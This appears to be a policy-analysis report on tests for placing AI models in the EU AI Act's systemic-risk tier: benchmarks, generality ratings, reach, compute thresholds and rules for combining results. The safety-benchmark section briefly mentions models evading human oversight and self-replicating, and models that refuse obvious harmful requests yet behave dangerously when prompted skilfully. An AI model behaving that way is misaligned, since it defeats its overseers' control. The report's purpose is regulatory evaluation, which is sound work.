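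The strongest evidence of decline concerns SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI now rates it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

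The audit also exposes a weakness in the saturation rule. About 82 of the 500 problems have faulty tests, so a model could lose up to 16 points for correct work, while one that remembers the published repair might still pass. If faulty questions keep every model well below 100%, the top three will never come within a point of that ceiling and the benchmark will never count as saturated. HumanEval shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Its three best scores in the trial were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so the one-point rule would have kept it, although the authors suspected that it no longer separated leading models. The rule does let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for bad questions, but it would be simpler to ask whether the differences between the leading models are larger than the measurement error.

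A regulator who waits for every benchmark to become widely accepted will also tend to choose tests that are close to saturation. Citations take time to accumulate, and developers improve their models on well-known tests in the meantime. The two most-cited benchmarks in the table, HumanEval and MATH, also had the least room for higher scores.

Using fewer tasks saves money but makes scores less precise. If a model succeeds half the time on a 50-task test, its score has a standard error of about seven percentage points. If the results were independent, a model with a true success rate of 50% would score higher than one with a true rate of 60% about one time in six. That error rate might be acceptable for an early screening test, but much less so for a score close to a legal cut-off.

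### Generality

A model can score high on a few benchmarks without being general, as the small models trained for school mathematics showed. With a test of generality, fewer of these narrow models would needlessly fall under the tier's rules. To run that test, a regulator needs to know which abilities each benchmark question requires, and a benchmark's name is a poor guide to those abilities.

The ADeLe method (short for Annotated Demand Levels) rates the questions first and the models afterwards. As the ADeLe Team explain in an essay promoting their own method, it uses 18 abilities, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of several sciences. The procedure has four steps:

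1. Experts write a rubric for each ability, describing what makes a question more or less demanding.
2. Evaluators use the rubrics to rate every question on all 18 abilities. A language model can do this once the rubrics are ready.
3. The model under test answers the questions.
4. For each ability, evaluators plot the model's success rate against the level of demand. The curve usually falls as questions become harder, and its position shows the model's level.

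Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly at reasoning level 3 and 45% at level 4. If its level is the point where it succeeds half the time, a straight line between the two results gives a level of about 3.9. Evaluators must also allow for a question's other demands, because a model may fail a hard reasoning question in chemistry only for lack of chemistry knowledge.

The ADeLe Team used the ratings to compare the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks is meant to test with the abilities its questions require. For MMLU-Pro, only one of six abilities appeared on both lists, a validity score of 17%. Nine benchmarks scored zero, and the best scored 40%. Benchmarks with varied names may therefore test much the same abilities, which is a serious problem for a battery that needs broad coverage.

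A model's ability levels also help predict which new questions it will get right. The team tested this on 15 models using AUROC, the chance that a prediction ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 for new questions from familiar tasks and from 0.73 to 0.85 for unfamiliar tasks. These predictions are accurate enough to be useful, and the small drop on unfamiliar tasks is encouraging for a regulator who cannot test every use of a model.

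The ADeLe Team chose their abilities in advance because statistical methods that extract abilities from benchmark results depend on which models are in the sample. If every model in a generation has an ability, that ability explains none of the differences between them, so the methods will miss it. Published analyses have found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and benchmarks. The same objection applies to how Hobbhahn and colleagues weight their scores. However, a list chosen in advance reflects the judgement of the people who chose it about which abilities matter.

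The Joint Research Centre's categorisation study applies ADeLe to the lower boundary of the Act, where the question is whether a model is general-purpose at all. Its authors start from 14 abilities, drawing on a long-established theory of human intelligence, and reduce them to four to limit the work for developers:

- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
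- quantitative and logical reasoning.

*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, a conference version of this work, describes a method for combining the results into a single measure of generality. The study sets no threshold and leaves regulators to decide which tools, such as web search or a calculator, a model may use during the test.

The same method could help check that a high score in the upper tier comes from broad ability, but it is not ready to decide cases by itself. ADeLe's first version dates from March 2025, and the newest models in the published results are from OpenAI's o1 generation. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since, and wants other researchers to help define newer versions. Nobody knows whether the existing rubrics can distinguish between these newer models until there are results for them.

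### Safety benchmarks

A model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) gives the example of a model with ordinary general scores that would still help someone carry out a cyberattack. It therefore proposes two triggers for the upper tier: high general capability, and harmful tendencies that show up in safety benchmarks.

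To control costs, he would test in two stages. He would give all general-purpose models cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, for example in simulated conversations. Only models above a minimum capability or intended for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, would get more expensive safety tests. An expert group would set the minimum.

Vanschoren does not specify exactly how the two triggers combine, but his argument makes sense only if either one can be enough. Requiring both would exclude highly capable models that behave well from the tier, which conflicts with the Commission's position that safety measures are no ground for exclusion. It would also exclude the weaker but dangerous models that he wants to include.

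However, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a provider could argue that a model with harmful tendencies but mediocre capabilities does not have such a risk. The criteria in Annex XIII do not mention harmful tendencies either, although the Commission can amend them. For now, poor safety results work better as evidence for designating an individual model than as a test that automatically puts a model in the tier.

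The available tests also vary in maturity. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing fairly mature, with benchmarks such as Meta's CyberSecEval that draw on industry standards. Several groups are developing tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. OpenAI's MakeMePay tests manipulation by having one AI try to persuade another to hand over money, which may reveal little about the AI's influence on people.

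His example for loss of control is the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI agent completes 50% of the time. This measures what an agent can do, not whether it tends to resist control, so it fits better with the capability tests. The metric is also nearing the limit of what METR can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

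General benchmarks cannot fill these gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the risks in the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to turn the Act's duties into concrete commitments. A language model labelled each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. Its labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

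| Capability or tendency in the Code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (presenting false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
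| Automated AI research | 0 |

Some counts differ by a few percent between the study's tables, but that hardly matters when the gaps are this large. Even the large counts overstate how much the benchmarks test. Most of the hallucination questions, for example, are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, where a wrong answer may only show that the model does not know the subject.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the Code's four main risks. They report coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because it consists mostly of questions about hallucination and bias, and it can count the same question more than once. Only 0.3% of the questions directly test manipulation or deception. The loss-of-control figure also overstates coverage, because 813 of its 844 questions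 concern alignment with human values, and those mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers commonly report, plus one newer set, and left out specialised cyber and biological tests. Their study therefore doesn't show that the missing subjects lack tests, only that a regulator who wants evidence about weapons or loss of control has to add tests designed for those subjects.

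Good scores, even on specialised safety benchmarks, are weak evidence that a model is safe. Prandi and colleagues cite research showing that general capability often explains high safety scores, in which case the benchmarks add little to a set of tests that already measures capability. They also warn that models may learn to refuse obviously harmful requests but still behave dangerously when prompted more skilfully. A bad score is more informative because it shows that the model can produce the harmful behaviour.

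### Reach

Reach matters for a different kind of harm. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on biases that have little effect in one conversation but could influence society when millions of people use the same model, such as a chatbot slightly favouring one political position. This can happen even if the model is not especially capable and its users intend no harm. Röttger and colleagues think these risks are less severe than those from the most capable models, but almost certainly already materialising.

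They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an article that the chatbot wrote does not. Otherwise, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model. They propose that companies offering access to a model report three numbers each month:

- registered users who send it more than a set number of requests through an app or website;
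- unique internet addresses that do the same without registration;
- users who send more than that number of requests through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model.

The minimum number of requests should be above one, to exclude people who try the model only once, but low enough to include casual users. The regulator would add up the figures from all companies that offer the same model, counting only use within the EU.

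The API figure can understate a model's reach, because one API customer may run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues solve this by having the company behind the app report its own users. Some people will then be counted more than once, for example because they use the same model through two apps, but the researchers expect the effect to be negligible.

They suggest requiring a company to report once it serves thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count as a risk factor only for models with millions of users. They give no exact thresholds because nobody yet has good data on how many people use each model. Reporting could start several months before the thresholds take effect, so that the regulator can set them using the reported user numbers.

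Public information and surveys are poor ways to estimate how many people in the EU used a particular model last month. Downloads, search volume and news coverage measure popularity rather than use, and survey respondents may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model produced the answer.

Counting users by model also leaves a loophole that the study doesn't address. A company that replaces its model every few months, or divides its users among several versions, could keep each version below the threshold even if the service has many millions of users. A regulator could prevent this by combining the user counts of versions that differ only slightly, but it would need a rule for deciding how small the differences must be.

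The proposed level is hard to compare with the figure of 10,000 registered business users already in Annex XIII, because the annex counts businesses that have access to a model, while Röttger and colleagues count people who use it. If 10,000 businesses had 100 active users each, they would have one million users in total, but 10,000 sole traders would have far fewer.

Whether to include reach among the tests depends on the purpose of the tier. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act provides a legal basis for considering it, since it names a significant impact on the market due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But many upper-tier duties, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, do little about political or cultural bias. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion based on reach alone could burden more providers and weaken the focus on the most capable models.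 If a regulator combined user numbers and capability in one score, a popular but mediocre model could outrank a more dangerous one with few users. It makes more sense to treat reach separately, as a reason to designate individual models.

### The tests side by side

Capability benchmarks are the best candidates for the main tests, provided that the regulator replaces those that no longer distinguish between models. The regulator can use compute to decide which models take them. The other tests are more useful for particular kinds of model than as parts of one general score.

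| Test | What it measures | When it is available | Cost | Error it can reduce | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Scale of training | Estimate before training | Very low | Needless capture of clearly weak models | Gate |
| Data size | Number of training tokens | Before training | Very low | Little beyond compute | Input to the compute estimate |
| Data quality | How much useful material the data contain | No agreed measure | Unknown | Missed models, in principle | None yet |
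| Hazardous or unusual data | Amount of material such as biological sequences | Before training | Low | Missed specialised models | Flag for extra tests |
| Capability benchmarks | Performance on general tasks | After training; forecasts earlier | Up to about $1,000 and three working days each | Both | Core of the battery |
| Generality (ADeLe) | Levels of separate abilities | After training | High at first, lower once the rubrics exist | Needless capture of narrow models | Check on benchmark results |
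| Safety benchmarks | Dangerous skills and harmful tendencies | After training | Often high | Missed models with a specific danger | Evidence for designation |
| Reach | People who use the model directly | After release, every month | Low for most providers | Missed models whose risk comes from wide use | Separate reason for designation |

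## Combining the results into one decision

A regulator using a battery of tests needs a rule for combining the results into one decision. The same results can put a model in the upper tier under one rule but not under another, so the rule matters as much as the tests. The regulator has five main options.

| Rule | When a model enters the tier | When the rule makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Any test suffices | It exceeds the cut-off on at least one test | Missed models do far more harm than needless captures |
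| All tests required | It exceeds the cut-off on every test | Needless captures do more harm than missed models |
| Weighted score | A weighted sum of its results reaches one cut-off | The tests are imperfect measures of the same thing |
| Sequence of gates | It passes each test in turn, cheapest first | The later tests are expensive |
| Rebuttable presumption | It exceeds the cut-off on one test, and its provider cannot show that it does not belong | One test is quick, and the provider holds the other evidence |

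The EU AI Act already combines an either-or rule with a presumption. A model enters the tier if it meets either condition in Article 51(1), and compute above a threshold creates a presumption that it meets one of them. Recital 111, in the European Commission's online text, calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold but does not specify how to combine the two. If a high benchmark score were enough on its own, the tier would widen to include capable models trained with little compute. Requiring both a high score and high compute would narrow the tier by exempting weak models trained with a lot of compute.

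### How each rule changes the errors

Suppose a regulator has two tests, and each misses 10% of the models that belong in the tier and wrongly captures 10% of those that do not. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake on one test doesn't make a mistake on the other more likely.

If any test suffices, the rule misses a model only when both tests miss it, which happens in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. But a model that does not belong stays out only if both tests clear it. The chance of that is 90% × 90% = 81%, so the rule wrongly captures 19%. Requiring both tests reverses the figures, with 19% misses and 1% needless captures. Here is the result for 1,000 imaginary models, 200 of which belong in the tier:

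| Rule | Missed models, out of 200 | Needless captures, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20 | 80 |
| Any test suffices | 2 | 152 |
| All tests required | 38 | 8 |

The "any" rule finds nearly every model that belongs in the tier, but 152 of the 350 models it places there should not be there. Neither "any" nor "all" works well with many tests, because their errors grow with the number of tests. With six independent tests of the same quality, "any" would wrongly include 47% of the models that do not belong, and "all" would miss 47% of those that do.

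A vote can reduce both errors. If a model has to pass two tests out of three, the rule is wrong only when at least two tests are wrong, which happens in 2.8% of cases for either kind of error. A weighted score can also reduce both errors, because accidentally high and low results partly cancel out. It uses more information than a vote because it accounts for how far each result is from the cut-off.

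All these gains shrink when the errors are correlated. The table repeats the example with two tests for three levels of correlation.

| Correlation between the errors | "Any": misses and needless captures | "All": misses and needless captures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% and 19% | 19% and 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% and 14.5% | 14.5% and 5.5% |
| 1 (always the same mistakes) | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% |

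At a correlation of 1, the extra test adds nothing. Real tests will fall somewhere between 0 and 1. Benchmarks often require similar skills, and a badly configured test run can lower a model's results on all of them. Every test can also easily miss a model that only just belongs in the tier. A regulator who already has four question-and-answer benchmarks may therefore gain more from a different kind of evidence than from a fifth.

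A sequence of gates works like an "all" rule. A model must meet the test at every gate to stay in the tier, so misses accumulate. Three independent gates that each wrongly release 5% of the models that belong in the tier would together release about 14%. Gates save money, but the accumulated misses are another reason to set the early cut-offs low.

With a rebuttable presumption, the outcome also depends on which providers have a reason to object. Suppose that when compute is the only test, needless captures and misses each occur at a rate of 10%. If half of the wrongly captured providers rebut the presumption and no other provider does, needless captures fall to 5%. Misses stay at 10% because providers outside the tier have no reason to ask to be included, so only designation by the regulator can reduce misses.

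### One score from four benchmarks

A regulator can choose the weights for a weighted score or derive them from data. Hobbhahn and colleagues derive them by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the columns contain much of the same information. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, given a fixed overall size for the weights. Later components describe the differences that remain.

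The first component's share of the variance (the total variation in the table) shows how closely the benchmarks move together. It would be about 25% if the four benchmarks were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. Hobbhahn and colleagues obtained 69%, followed by 18% and 6% for the next two components.

They took the method from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, who applied it to 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes from the same developer, built in much the same way. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the top three explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. But PCA finds whatever most separates the models in the table,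 which may not be what a legislator meant to measure.

The calculation for the Joint Research Centre's study has four steps:

1. Run every benchmark on models with a wide range of abilities.
2. For each benchmark, subtract the average result and divide by the spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results does not dominate.
3. Compute the first component, which gives each benchmark a weight.
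4. Fold these steps into one formula, which anyone can apply to a new model.

For the four benchmarks in the trial, the formula is:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Results enter as fractions, so 73.5% becomes 0.735. All four benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, between 23% and 26% each. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because results on it vary less. The published weights imply a spread of about 15 percentage points on GPQA-diamond and 24 on HumanEval.

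As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but any other reference model would work the same way. The table shows what each benchmark adds to the scores of four models.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% → 1.91 | 76.3% → 1.98 | 71.4% → 1.86 | 73.2% → 1.90 |
| GPQA-diamond | 43.9% → 1.44 | 55.1% → 1.80 | 44.9% → 1.47 | 35.9% → 1.17 |
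| MATH-level-5 | 47.6% → 1.09 | 66.2% → 1.52 | 60.3% → 1.39 | 45.2% → 1.04 |
| HumanEval | 90.2% → 1.79 | 88.4% → 1.75 | 82.3% → 1.63 | 82.9% → 1.64 |
| Constant | −5.25 | −5.25 | −5.25 | −5.25 |
| Score from the printed formula | 0.98 | 1.81 | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| Published score | 0.99 | 1.83 | 1.11 | 0.52 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B are above the cut-off, and Llama 3.1 405B is below it. The calculated scores are slightly lower than the published ones because the weights printed in the study are rounded. As a result, GPT-4o, whose score is supposed to be the cut-off, gets 0.98 and falls below it. A legal text would have to give the exact weights or require the same rounded weights for the cut-off and every new score.

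Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the benchmarks either count for 25% each or have weights set by the regulator with expert advice. They think equal weights would lose very little accuracy, and their data support this. A plain average gives DeepSeek-V3 71.5%, Qwen2.5-72B 64.7%, GPT-4o 63.8% and Llama 3.1 405B 59.3%. Across all 33 models in the trial, the same nine are at or above GPT-4o under both methods. A regulator who has to explain the rule to companies and courts should probably prefer the average, at least while the benchmarks have similar spreads.

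### Where the score and the compute threshold disagree

The table combines the published scores with the compute estimates from the section on training compute. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP sorts the last three models the opposite way.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute in FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Capability score | 0.52 | 1.11 | 1.83 |
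| Compute above 10^25 | In | Out | Out |
| Score of at least 0.99 | Out | In | In |
| Either test suffices | In | In | In |
| Both tests required | Out | Out | Out |
| Gate at 10^24, then the score | Out | In | In |

The tier could contain all three models or none of them, depending only on how the regulator combines the same two test results. A proposal to add benchmarks to a compute threshold is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the rule for combining them.

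The comparison also shows that the score contains information the compute figure lacks. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B provide the best evidence, because each is far from both cut-offs. Qwen2.5-72B is weaker evidence because its compute is 78% of the threshold. Two ways of counting compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so another count could put it above the threshold.

This disagreement does not prove that the score is right and compute is wrong, because nobody has an independent list of the models that belong in the tier. It also depends on the reference model. All three models would be in the tier with a cut-off of 0.5, but none would be with OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference, at 2.79. Three models whose developers published the necessary figures also cannot show how often the two tests disagree in general.

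Ruan and colleagues offer an explanation for the reversal. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Within a family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), but each family has its own line. The Joint Research Centre's data show the same pattern. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score −1.80, −0.02 and 0.52, while Qwen2.5 rises from −0.17 at 7 billion parameters to 1.11 at 72 billion. Compute therefore ranks one developer's models well, but it can misrank models from different developers even when their compute differs tenfold.

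Better methods widen these differences over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, faster than the earlier estimate of 2.8 times. The estimate is very uncertain, since their results for three Llama families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

The score may also partly measure model size indirectly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, tested this on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. PCA's first component explained at least 73% of the variance in every run. In a typical run, the number of parameters accounted for about half of the variation in that component (R² of 0.53), although PCA had no information about size. Kearns concludes that PCA misidentifies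 scale as a capability, and proposes a statistical model that explicitly accounts for size.

The thesis supports a weaker conclusion. If size accounts for half of the variation, other factors account for the rest. When Kearns used each method to predict results on tasks left out of the analysis, the average error was 3.56 with size alone, 1.47 with PCA and 1.16 with the new model. The new model's improvement over PCA was not statistically significant, but the benchmark results clearly contained more information than the parameter count. The abilities in Kearns's own model also rise with size, as one would expect if larger models really are more capable. Because compute and the capability score are not independent tests, a regulator who combines them will reduce errors by less than the 1% and 19% example suggests.

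### Running the gates on 33 models

To avoid testing every model on every benchmark, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three steps. The percentages are only illustrations.

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% leaves the process and stays out of the tier.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. A model leaves if it scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively".
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the full score.

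The MMLU-Pro gate removes 19 of the 33 models in the trial, leaving 14. The next step uses GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and its outcome depends on whether "and" means that a model is removed only if it fails both benchmarks or if it fails either one. Llama 3.1 405B failed GPQA-diamond with 35.9% but narrowly passed MATH-level-5 with 45.2%, so it goes on to the last step under the first reading and is removed under the second. The same is true of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which passed GPQA-diamond with 44.4% but failed MATH-level-5 with 37.7%.

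| Reading of "and" | Models that reach the last step | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| A model leaves if it fails both benchmarks | 13 | Goes on |
| A model leaves if it fails either benchmark | 11 | Leaves |

In this trial, the ambiguity does not change which models end up in the tier. Llama and Claude 3 Opus score 0.52 and 0.49, well below the cut-off, so the last step would exclude them anyway. But the wording determines whether their developers must pay for the most expensive tests, and with other models or a lower cut-off, it could also affect which models are in the tier. The more lenient reading is safer because the full score can still exclude a weak model, while a strong model dropped early would not be reconsidered.

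In these data, all nine models at or above GPT-4o's score pass every gate under both readings, so the gates cause no extra misses. Running the two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, on every model would take 66 test runs, and the gates reduce this to 22 or 26.

Their weakness is that one bad result ends the process. DeepSeek-R1 got only 50% on MMLU-Pro because of a faulty test setup, and would have dropped out at once. A specialised model could drop out just as early if it scored, say, 60% on MMLU-Pro, 70% on GPQA-diamond, 40% on MATH-level-5 and 60% on HumanEval. Its score on GPQA-diamond, the science test, would be close to the best in the trial (72%), but it would drop out before anyone ran that test.

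### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues changed their data in several ways and used Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking of the models changed. This rank correlation compares the order of every pair of models. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if half of them switch. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 pairs switched.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
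|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random noise, 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise, 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) |
| One of the four benchmarks removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 10 of the 33 models removed | 0.99 |
| 20 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 models removed | 0.81 |

The overall ranking is stable, and the weights depend little on which models are in the table. However, a tier threshold depends only on the order near the cut-off, and the order there can change even when tau is high. For example, Qwen2.5-72B ranks above GPT-4o only because of its result on MATH-level-5. It would rank below GPT-4o if that benchmark were removed and the other weights stayed the same, even though the tau for removing it is 0.92.

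Noise has a similar effect. An error of 2.5 points on each benchmark produces a typical error of about 0.13 in the score. Mistral Large is 0.05 below the cut-off, so noise of that size would lift it into the tier about one time in three. Qwen2.5-72B would drop out about one time in five. These estimates keep the cut-off fixed at 0.99. Because the outcomes are this uncertain, the regulator should repeat the tests or set a margin around the cut-off in which it looks at more evidence.

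In the main text, Hobbhahn and colleagues call the method clearly robust enough for practical purposes. The annex is more cautious, describing the robustness tests as preliminary and asking for more rigorous ones. The authors also acknowledge several other limits:

- Nobody has fully demonstrated what the components mean, and finding out would take more experiments.
- The score can only be as general as the benchmarks and models behind it.
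- The population of models changes quickly, which can make the results unstable.
- Any policy that uses the method should allow the regulator to replace it when a better one appears.

The data also need more checking. In the results table, Llama 2 7B, a small and old model, scored 73% on the hardest mathematics problems and 8% on MMLU-Pro, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 74%. Llama's mathematics score is almost certainly wrong, and may be one of the few missing entries that the researchers filled in statistically. Such errors affect the averages and spreads used to calculate the weights. The formula also covers only four of the six proposed benchmarks. Adding the two agent benchmarks would produce new weights and possibly a different ranking, so the formula illustrates the method but is not ready for a regulator to adopt.

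### One number or several

A weighted sum lets a strong result make up for a weak one. This is useful when the weak result is an accident, but it hides real differences in skill. The hypothetical science specialist would score only 0.71 even if it passed the gates, so it would stay out of the tier despite being able to answer very hard science questions.

The best-developed single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how sharply results rise with capability:

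expected result of model m on benchmark b = σ(α × (C − D))

σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is 0.5 above the difficulty and the slope is 2, it should score 73%. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

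The index has a practical advantage over the PCA formula because models do not all have to take the same tests. As long as enough models have tests in common, the regulator can compare an old model with a new one that took harder tests. This would help whenever the regulator drops a saturated benchmark from the battery.

It has drawbacks as a legal measure, though. Epoch AI explains that a model's value can shift slightly when new models or benchmarks enter the data, even if nobody retests it. That alone could move a provider close to the cut-off into a different tier. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A regulator could avoid the shifting values by freezing the calculation between reviews, much as the PCA formula fixes its weights and averages.

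Ho and colleagues concede that capability is not really a single number, but they use a single index for simplicity. It works fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. But the exceptions follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field.

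Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses PCA to examine these patterns. The first component explains about half of the variance. The second is only borderline significant and separates out models that are good at agent tasks but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models typically are. According to the essay, the first component may be large either because one deep ability improves performance on everything or because developers work on many separate skills at once to meet customer demand for all of them.

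Benchmark results look much the same whether a model has one deep ability or its developers build each skill separately, but the difference matters a great deal to a regulator. If there is one deep ability, a high score on mathematics and programming is also evidence about dangerous skills that nobody has tested. If skills are built separately, the score is much weaker evidence, and a company could greatly improve one skill with little effect on the score. The "Claudiness" pattern is slight evidence for separate skills. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) treats the question as still open.

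One alternative is to give each model several scores. A four-axis extension of Epoch's index separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and older question-and-answer tests. It predicts left-out results better than a single axis. But only about 6% of model-benchmark pairs had a result, and repeated runs produced different axes until extra assumptions were added. One of the added assumptions was that each new release in a series tends to be better than the last. That is reasonable for research but awkward for regulation, because a model could get a higher score partly for being new.

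The ADeLe Team object to extracting abilities from a population of models at all. They find it inconsistent to claim that language models have only one to three abilities while also calling their skills "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look similar. They also criticise Epoch's index for using a scale that shifts as models and benchmarks change.

Freezing the weights between reviews answers part of this criticism, but a single score still loses detail. ADeLe's profiles of 18 abilities keep that detail, but a regulator still needs a rule for turning them into one decision. With 18 abilities, an "any" rule would capture many models needlessly, and an "all" rule would miss almost every model with a weak spot.

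A single score is defensible for the general test in the AI Act, because having high-impact capabilities means matching the most advanced models overall. Specific dangers need separate tests, so that a low mathematics score cannot cancel out a high score on a cyberattack test. But each separate test adds false alarms. Four independent tests that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models would together flag 19% of them. This is another reason to use such results as evidence for designation.

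## Setting the cut-off and changing it over time

Whichever rule a regulator uses to combine its tests, it needs a cut-off, and the right one depends on what the tier is for. A regulator might want to catch:

- the few most advanced models, however capable they happen to be;
- every model above a fixed level of danger;
- as many models as it has the staff to examine.

These aims may lead to the same threshold at first, but they soon diverge. Suppose a regulator chose 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the EU AI Act entered into force. If the training compute of leading models kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold that kept pace with them would have reached 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP two years later. A threshold that tracked a constant level of capability would have fallen to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, on the central estimate of algorithmic progress. The two thresholds would differ by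 a factor of more than 100, and better measurement could not settle which aim is right.

A fixed level of danger is the most natural aim for a safety law, but it is hard to turn into a number. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends comparing the risk with a base case (for example, what the same person could do without the model), deciding how large an increase counts as substantial, and leaving a margin of safety. But for rare catastrophes, such estimates rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. The paper recommends accepting "good, not perfect" thresholds and erring on the side of safety, which in practice means capturing more models needlessly.

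Staff numbers are easier to measure. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. If a full examination took four people three months, the unit could complete at most 36 examinations a year. This limit is a poor basis for the cut-off by itself, because a government could then shrink the tier by cutting the unit's budget. It works better as a check on a cut-off that the regulator has chosen for other reasons.

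### Why a model can leave the EU's upper tier

The EU definition of high-impact capabilities suits a tier meant to catch the most advanced models, because its standard rises whenever those models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept the consequence that an unchanged model can leave the tier when the regulator raises the cut-off.

This is odd if the tier is meant to limit danger, because a model that can help someone break into a hospital's network can still do so after a better model comes out. Erben and colleagues give one reason to remove the older model from the tier anyway: society builds up resilience to the harm, and newer AI models may help defend against it. This is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can find and repair with the newer models, but less so for dangers with no ready defence.

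How the threshold should change depends on whether the regulator wants to learn about new capabilities or control access to them. A threshold that rises with the most advanced models catches the first model with a new skill, so the regulator learns about the skill early. But a cheaper model with the same skill may fall below the threshold a year later, so this approach does not reliably control access. Erben and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers.

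Designation helps only partly, because its test of equivalent capabilities also becomes harder to meet as the leading models improve. The Commission might therefore have to designate an older but still dangerous model based on its impact.

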